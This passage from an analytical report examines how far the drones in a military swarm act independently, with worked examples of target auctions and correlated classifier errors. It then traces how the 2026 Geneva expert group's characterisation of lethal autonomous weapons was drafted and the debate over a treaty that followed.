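A Northrop Grumman drone that loses a job to a neighbour's better bid fails this test, although it could have done the job alone. A drone can also pass the test without being able to do the whole job alone. CCAST used five drones to survey a building, one for each side and one for the roof. If each had followed a fixed order, such as "photograph the north side at noon", none would have responded to the others, but one drone's pictures alone would have made a poor survey. Functional independence is close to passing this test, and a drone that can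 fly alone does not necessarily have it.

### Independent for seconds, dependent over minutes

Herbert Simon, from whom Schraagen borrowed the idea of bounded rationality, also described parts that are only partly independent. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through their combined behaviour. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the temperature evens out within each room long before it evens out between rooms.

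A swarm in flight fits this description fairly well. Each drone adjusts its motors many times a second in response to its own sensors, and for a few seconds a drone 50 metres away hardly affects it. Over several minutes, though, other drones get in its way. On 16 November 2021, CCAST placed 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots in its launch area and launched as many as it could at once. In the first hour, Brown and Adams counted 241 occasions when an aircraft went up to a minute without finding a clear route, and 195 of these lasted less than 30 seconds.

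A blocked aircraft hovered while it looked for another route. If its battery lasts 15 minutes, hovering for 30 seconds uses about 3% of its flight time, and ten such delays use a third. The delay depends mainly on how many neighbours there are rather than which ones, as Simon's long-run condition requires. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots improved a swarm's total output at first, though each robot achieved less. Beyond a certain number, adding more made the swarm perform worse.

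The assignment of targets does not fit Simon's description. A single message from one particular drone can change another drone's target immediately.

### An auction with a lost message

Suppose an operator has selected a radar and a missile launcher as targets, and drones A, B and C can attack either. Each drone bids the number of seconds it needs to reach each target, and the software chooses the assignment of drones to targets with the lowest total time.

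| Drone | Seconds to the radar | Seconds to the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 40 |

Drone A is closest to both targets. Sending A to the radar and C to the launcher takes 20 + 40 = 60 seconds in total, but sending B to the radar and A to the launcher takes 25 + 30 = 55. The software chooses the second assignment and keeps C in reserve.

Now suppose a central program never receives B's bid. It can choose only between A and C, so it sends A to the radar and C to the launcher. Because of the lost message, A has a different target, C joins the attack and B stays idle, although all three drones work perfectly. The harm is slight, since each target still gets one drone and the total rises by only five seconds.

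The same loss can have worse consequences when each drone, rather than a central program, calculates the assignment from the bids it has received. Suppose B's bid reaches C but not A. B and C have all the bids, so B attacks the radar and C stays in reserve. A lacks B's bid, so it calculates that C should attack the launcher and attacks the radar itself. Two drones hit the radar and none hits the launcher. If the commander assessed the danger to civilians near the radar assuming one warhead, her assessment no longer fits the attack.

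Northrop Grumman chose central assignment partly because it made clear which drone would take which job and needed fewer messages, but a drone out of contact with the centre gets no job. At an exercise in Georgia, another company, Heron Systems, replaced the central program with a decentralised one, which let drones take on jobs when they could reach only one another. The drones then depended on one another's messages instead of the centre's.

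Designers can also have drones send each message many times. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal in 2026 that the company designs for the loss of up to 90% of data packets. At that rate, if packets were lost independently, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance that at least one arrived (1 − 0.9²²), and 44 would give 99%. But a jammer can block many packets in a row, so the attempts may all fail together. Repeated messages also take up radio capacity that the other drones need.

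Designers must also specify what a drone does when no message arrives. Kupriienko says that a drone with no link at all stops synchronising with the group and does not carry out its last task. Russia's V2U drones rely on sight instead. The Straits Times reports that different wing colours set their order of attack, and that a drone takes over a target if the one before it misses. A V2U that loses sight of its predecessor may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow. Kupriienko's drones need the group's messages to attack, which makes them less independent but probably safer when communication fails.

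### Three classifiers with the same fault

Drones that exchange no messages can still fail together. Suppose three drones photograph a vehicle, each drone's recognition software is wrong 10% of the time, and the swarm accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three run the same model and fail on the same vehicles, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single drone.

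Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A real swarm would probably fall between the two extremes, because identical software may give different answers for pictures taken from different angles. Suppose that all three drones get the same 5% of vehicles wrong, perhaps because of a new camouflage pattern, and that the rest of each drone's errors are independent. Each drone is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as with fully independent errors.

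A unanimous answer can be even more misleading. If each of three drones is wrong in one case in ten, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when their errors are fully shared. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would then underestimate the chance of a unanimous error by a factor of 100.

Sharing results can also spread one drone's mistake. The Northrop Grumman drones recorded one another's sightings, and some of their behaviours used these records, so a false sighting could have affected drones that had never observed the place. The exercises are poor evidence of how often this would happen in war, because software can recognise a printed tag much more easily than it can distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

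### How much slack the swarm has

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents even if people design and run them carefully. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one passes straight to the other. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns, based on this theory, that at least some autonomous weapons would probably have both properties or belong to larger systems that do.

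The CCAST launches were complex in Perrow's sense. In simulations, for instance, drones returning with low batteries could block others near the launch area. But the coupling was fairly loose, since a blocked drone could hover and try again. The human commander could also clear congestion, and did so on 16 November by nudging vehicles and cancelling tasks.

Drones have less time to correct errors during an attack. Two drones diving at the same target a second apart have no time to replan, and in a V2U queue one drone's error can pass directly to those behind it. A human operator may not be able to correct these errors either. Kupriienko says that a pilot can step in when something goes wrong with one drone, but that one operator physically cannot control 20.

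A designer can use Perrow's theory to look for moments when a delay or mistake in one drone leaves the others no time to adjust. The theory does not establish how often a particular swarm will have an accident, and it offers no simple measure of complexity for comparing a swarm of three drones with one of 300.

### Why testing each drone is not enough

In the voting example, an engineer who tests each classifier separately learns that each has a 10% error rate, but not how often they fail on the same vehicles. The majority's error rate depends on this and could be 2.8%, 5.8% or 10%.

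Northrop Grumman's team had a similar problem with its radios. Its standard messaging software did not work for more than a few tens of drones on a shared radio network. With more drones, so many radios transmitted at once that messages were lost, the drones sent them again, and the network became practically unusable. Testing one radio alone could not have shown this fault, because the other radios caused it.

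The amount of traffic explains why a larger group can behave so differently. If 200 drones each send a status report separately to the other 199, they make 200 × 199 = 39,800 transmissions, compared with 200 if each drone broadcasts its report once to the whole group. Taranta and colleagues switched to software that broadcasts. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the group. Three drones form three pairs, but 174 vehicles form 174 × 173 ÷ 2 = 15,051.

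Even a test of the whole group can mislead if engineers measure the wrong thing. When Brown and Adams simulated launches, the most congested swarms had the fewest separate blockages. Vehicles stuck near the launch area stayed stuck, so they had little chance to run into new obstacles. The total time vehicles spent blocked was a much better measure of congestion.

One of the Northrop Grumman team's computers could simulate about ten drones using their real software, or more than 100 using a simplified imitation. Engineers simulating a large group on one machine therefore had to leave out much of what makes an individual drone go wrong.

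### Four engineering remedies and their costs

Engineers can limit how drones affect one another by restricting them to a fixed set of messages. Vehicles in Northrop Grumman's swarm communicated mainly through three types of message, and Heron Systems could replace the assignment program without rebuilding the drones. But drones that use the same message format may still interpret its contents differently. If one company's drones bid in seconds and another's in metres, every message will be valid, but the resulting assignment will be meaningless because the bids can't be compared.

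Some recent evidence suggests that swarming software can run on many drones. Auterion, an American company, has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of the computers that run its swarming software, Nemyx. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of several drones using Nemyx to hit targets in quick succession. The video shows that the software can work, but not how often it fails or how well it would coordinate drones from different makers.

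Separating drones in space makes them less likely to collide or block one another. CCAST's vehicles could misjudge their position by up to five metres, so the team's rule was to keep them five metres apart before launch. At that spacing, a planned swarm of 240 would not have fitted in the launch area. In simulations, increasing the spacing to about four metres reduced congestion, but going wider made little difference. Launching in two waves also helped, but too many waves made congestion worse. Giving each drone its own area during a mission reduces flexibility somewhat, because a drone cannot help a neighbour across the boundary.

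The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones so that they do not collide. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The ministry says the technology helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. This is encouraging evidence that route planning works at the front, but the ministry wants to expand the programme, and deliveries do not measure collisions avoided. Cargo drones also do not have to divide up targets.

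Using different kinds of sensors can make errors less likely to coincide. A painted decoy may fool a video camera but look cold to a thermal one. The extra equipment adds cost and weight and drains the battery, which matters because swarms rely on cheap drones. CCAST's aircraft cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and Brown and Adams write that sensors and computers at such prices could not support rapid, accurate avoidance of other vehicles. Engineers also need a rule for what happens when the sensors disagree. Ukraine's cargo drones fly without GPS, so losing it would not disable them all, but they could still fail together if they all relied on the same substitute. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions for its software, but that figure does not measure how often several drones made the same mistake.

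The remaining remedy is to test the whole swarm, which is expensive because somebody has to transport, launch and recover all the vehicles. Brown and Adams checked whether simulation could replace some of this work by simulating the 16 November plan 20 times. The simulated swarm had an average of 38 blockages at the start, compared with 31 in the real swarm. The number of blockages over time had a correlation of 0.82 with the real flight, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the durations of the blockages had a correlation of 0.996.

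The second correlation is less impressive than it looks, because most blockages were short in both cases and any two sets of mostly short delays would match well. Brown and Adams also chose a day without network outages and left out the next day, when strong winds disrupted the swarm. The simulation had no enemy, so it produced many blockages near one heavily defended building. The real drones had none there because hostile tags had already sent them back. The simulation is therefore good evidence about crowding in fair conditions, but much weaker evidence about a battle.

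The Ukrainian missions are a harsher test, but most public accounts of them describe successes and come from companies and officers who support the technology. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because their radio networks are hard to expand. The Northrop Grumman team had the same problem years earlier.

### When the parts stay independent

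If they have enough room, the drones in a swarm fly independently for long enough to keep themselves stable and on course. They recognise targets independently only if their sensors and software do not fail on the same things. They choose targets independently only if somebody decides each drone's role beforehand and nothing the other drones do can change it.

A salvo of British Brimstone missiles comes close to meeting this last condition, since the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. But if designers let the second missile take over the first one's target after a miss, the second missile's target depends on whether the first one hits.

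Much of a swarm's military value comes from this kind of dependence. Auterion's chief executive says that when Nemyx loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target. This requires the drones to be functionally integrated, a term also used in the Geneva negotiations. An army cannot have this advantage if each drone's target is always independent of the others. It can still decide which messages may change a drone's target, and whether a drone that stops receiving them should attack, wait or turn back.

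## How the Geneva talks came to characterise autonomous weapons

In September 2026, after talks that began in 2014, states in the Group of Governmental Experts agreed in Geneva on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's chair called the description a "working characterization", and the group's report is not binding.

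Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Together, they must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills somebody, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He considers it a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves important questions open.

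### How the wording changed

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists eleven full or partial versions up to September 2025 in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That month, delegates discussed a new version of the characterisation on a Thursday and further wording from the Red Cross the next day, as Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

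The table compares the main versions. The December wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the June wording.

| Clause | Before December 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts are joined | "Integrated combination" (November 2024) | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Functionally integrated technological components" | Components "operating together" |
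| What the system does | "Identify" dropped in May 2025, leaving "select and engage" | Can identify, select and engage | The same | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |
| Who does not intervene | A human "user" | A human operator, while the system performs these tasks | A human operating the system | A human being operating the system |
| Loss of life | A separate definition of "lethal" | In a subparagraph | Not in the main clause | In the main clause |
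| Targets that people set beforehand | No separate subparagraph | Setting a target's parameters does not exclude a weapon | Describing possible targets does not exclude it, but choosing the specific target does | The same distinction, with the phrase "specific group of targets" |

### A radar, a targeting program and a launcher

Suppose a navy buys a radar, a targeting program and a missile launcher from three companies and connects them. The radar detects a ship, the program compares the echo with stored profiles and selects the ship for attack, and the launcher fires at the coordinates it receives. No part is an autonomous weapon by itself, because the radar has no missiles and the launcher doesn't choose its target. The navy could therefore claim to own only a sensor, some software and an ordinary launcher.

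This argument fails because of the words "functionally integrated". The navy has joined the three parts to perform one function together, finding and attacking a ship, so they count as one weapon under the drafts of December and June. The parts need not be functionally independent of one another, and in this battery a false radar echo would pass straight to the launcher.

The phrase also kept some equipment out of the characterisation. Sari's test is whether a component is necessary for the weapon to operate. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. But a launcher can also fire a missile without a radar, so the test separates the radar from the weather station only if "operate" means finding and hitting a ship.

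An American proposal would have made this clearer by referring to components "whose integrative functions enable the system to" perform the tasks in the characterisation. New Zealand's delegate understood the original phrase in much the same way, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August.

The adopted text replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together", which the chair said had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent. Engineers design a launcher and its radar to work together, whereas parts of a military network may combine for a single attack. For example, one sensor detects a vehicle, a program elsewhere checks it, and whichever launcher is best placed fires. A network of three sensors,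 two programs and four launchers has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible combinations of one of each, and perhaps nobody will know in advance which one will carry out an attack. Lawyers who review new weapons would have to decide whether to examine each combination or the whole network.

Sari goes further in EJIL: Talk!, claiming that, on a literal reading, a single sensor might fall within the characterisation because it can contribute to an attack. That seems too strong, because grammatically the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and a sensor alone cannot engage anything. The sensor might still need a legal review as part of the combination, which is the practical consequence Sari has in mind.

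### Putting a person between the parts

Suppose a sailor sits between the program and the launcher. The program displays a ship's coordinates, and she types them in. If she examines the ship through a camera and decides whether to attack it, she selects the target and the battery is not autonomous. If her orders are to type in whatever appears, she contributes nothing to the choice, yet the launcher cannot fire until she acts. Paragraph 25 does not specify whether copying the coordinates counts as intervention. The December draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", so a critic could have argued that she was not really performing any of those tasks.

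The navy could also move her to the input side of the program. If she copies radar readings into the program, which then picks a ship and fires by itself, she takes part only in identification. But the characterisation covers only systems that can do all three tasks without intervention, so the navy could claim that its battery is excluded.

Some states had worried that adding "identify" would make the characterisation too narrow, and this is one way it could do so. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added subparagraph A to address that concern when he restored the word in December 2025.

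Sari would have left "identify" out and let "select" include it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he points out that people and machines share the work of identifying and selecting targets. Before launch, people decide what kind of object to attack, build the profile that the weapon will look for, and set how close a match must be; the weapon then looks for matches. The question of whether "the machine" identifies the target therefore has no simple answer, and Sari would rather ask who performs each part of the work. He adds that, under his broader sense of "select", a token human contribution would not take a weapon outside the characterisation.

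A sailor who copies every set of coordinates acts much like the Israeli officers who said they approved the names Lavender produced as a formality. SIPRI concluded from an earlier rolling text that decision-support systems of this kind would fall outside the characterisation, and the adopted wording does not clearly include them.

The characterisation may cover weapons whose approval step is optional. On the last day of the session, the chair recorded how the group understood paragraph 25, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its intended purpose or primary function. If the battery has a setting that lets the program fire directly, it is capable of attacking without the sailor even on days when she approves every shot. The same reasoning could cover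 a drone whose software waits for its pilot only because somebody has switched that option on. Under the American directive, by contrast, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous because of how its makers and users intend it to work.

### Which targets people have already chosen

Under the December draft, a weapon is not excluded from the characterisation merely because an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". A Harpy therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even though its crew loads the radar frequencies. Schraagen asked whether programming a class of targets amounts to selecting them, and under this draft at least, it does not. But the wording was too broad, because a pilot who enters the coordinates of one building also sets a target's parameters.

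The later drafts split the rule into two sentences. Under the first, a weapon still meets the characterisation when people determine a set of possible targets or those targets' characteristics. The second excludes a weapon when people have determined the specific target or group of targets.

Delegates then argued about where to put the word "specific". The chair proposed "specific group of targets", while the Red Cross and several states preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate explained that the chair's version might let a weapon pick individual targets from a broad category, while the alternative would require a person to have determined each one. An officer who marks five tanks on a screen satisfies both versions. An officer who orders an attack on "the enemy's tanks east of the river" has named a group that might be called specific, but has not determined which tanks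 are in it.

The chair kept his wording but explained it narrowly. The group must be one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that decides which members of a class to attack still falls within the characterisation.

Brazil had wanted the exclusion to take account of the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland's delegate supported this because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. If an officer identifies five trucks at a crossroads as a military convoy, five different trucks may be there when a munition arrives three hours later. The chair's explanation of "specific group" includes no time limit, so Ireland's concern about a loophole still applies.

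### What "lethal" adds

Panama's delegate objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in international humanitarian law, because that law also protects civilians from injury and civilian property from damage. But the group's mandate concerned *lethal* autonomous weapons, and some states wanted the characterisation to reflect this.

Subparagraph B of the drafts had dealt with the disagreement over lethality by providing that a weapon still qualifies if it can be used without killing anyone. In August South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the main clause while keeping the subparagraph. Ireland thought this would upset the compromise. New Zealand warned that the change would need an explicit explanation that "lethal" refers to what the weapon can do, since a particular attack might only injure people or damage objects.

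The adopted main clause refers to loss of life, but the chair's explanation comes close to what New Zealand asked for. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar therefore still qualifies, because it could have killed a crew, while a device that can only drop a net over small drones probably does not. If later negotiators accept the chair's explanation, the change seems to exclude few of the weapons in dispute, because almost any missile or bomb can kill.

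### Who verifies the target

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, legal characterisation and individuation. Legal characterisation means deciding whether an object of that kind is a lawful target. Individuation means confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one that has been characterised. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

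He applies this division to two weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli company Rafael, has an automatic recognition mode that learns before a strike what types of target look like and searches for them with a camera.

| Part of verification | Weapon aimed at a chosen target | Harpy | SPICE-250 in recognition mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People, before launch | The weapon receives radar signals | The weapon's camera views the area |
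| Assessing reliability | People | The weapon, using a threshold people have set | The weapon, by comparing the image with what it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People | People, who decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets | People, but the weapon recognises the targets by visible features that stand in for the legal ones |
| Individuation | People | The weapon picks the radar | The weapon picks the object and must keep track of it until it strikes |

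People do the legal characterisation for both weapons, but Sari thinks the SPICE-250 does a larger share of the work than the Harpy. A radar's signal is fairly direct evidence of what the radar is. A rocket launcher and a civilian lorry may have the same outline, so a correct visual match can still lead to an unlawful attack.

Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty when activating such a weapon, because no particular target exists yet to verify. This conflicts with the position of the Red Cross, which regards activation as the start of the attack. It wants users to be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, and it would reserve legal determinations for people. Sari replies that matching sensor data with a profile is already part of verification. He also notes that the Red Cross expects attackers to keep gathering information during an attack,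 which only the machine can do if nobody is in contact with it. He argues that if people had to finish every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the Red Cross does not claim.

His argument is weaker for a small area of sea that holds only enemy warships, because users could establish beforehand that any match would be a military objective. People could also disagree about what "feasible" means. A commander might claim that she checked everything she could before launch, but critics could answer that further checks were impossible only because she chose a weapon she could not contact.

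Sari sees three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessments itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off any attack that would require assessments it cannot make. This last option is hard to apply to the Harpy, which has no camera and cannot detect a clinic next to its target. Its users would have to rule out civilian harm by limiting where and when they launch it, which brings Sari's position close to the limits the Red Cross recommends.

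### What states removed in September

The June draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the adopted report omits these properties. Sari treated them as the condition for delegating verification to a machine, because operators need to know in advance how the machine will perform the task and to account afterwards for what it did.

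According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also lost its references to design and development, dropped ethical considerations, and narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law. The December draft had required states to take the group's prohibitions and other measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these weapons. The chair described the relevant law slightly more broadly, saying that the remaining requirement for human judgement served compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict".

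Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which of them demanded each deletion. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's official adoption date is Friday 4 September, but delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished after midnight.

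The paragraphs on the weapon itself list weapons and technological components, and people appear only as operators who do not intervene, so the description is not socio-technical. This narrow boundary is probably right for a characterisation, since a wider one would leave hardly any weapon to regulate.

Much of the rest of the December draft was about people and organisations, including the chain of command, operators' training, understandable displays, automation bias and investigations after an incident. Many of the draft's measures were things that states "should" do rather than must. By the chair's account, the adopted report still contains measures for the different stages of a weapon's life and requirements on human control and accountability, which cover a good deal of the socio-technical view.

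The deletions in September weakened this part of the text most. Rules that covered only use would apply to the captain of the Vincennes, but not to the designers' earlier decision to leave the rate of altitude change off his ship's displays. Reviewers might catch such a flaw in a legal review, which the report still covers, if they considered how the crew would use the weapon as well as its effects. Removing traceability from the text also makes it easier to field a weapon that leaves investigators no record of why it attacked.

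### Binding rules or national guidelines

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority alone cannot start negotiations.

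Austria wanted to turn the agreed elements into a protocol and argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, he accepted that people must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. He also claimed the weapons could reduce harm.

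Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations, which its delegate read out a few hours before adoption. The delegate said that the word "must" in the report reflects only obligations that each state already has, and that Türkiye is not a party to the first Additional Protocol. The delegate added that references to human control do not create new legal standards or require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria accepted the same text but disagreed with Türkiye about its purpose.

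### Two more years

In October, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the convention's Review Conference, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that on 29 October, in a committee of the United Nations General Assembly, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate an instrument.

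The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the proposed approach and estimates that around 100 countries supported binding rules.

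Under its new mandate, which runs through 2027 and 2028, the group will continue to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate.

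Any state that opposes a binding protocol in 2028 can still block it within the convention. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested that supporters could instead start negotiations through the General Assembly, Anews reports.
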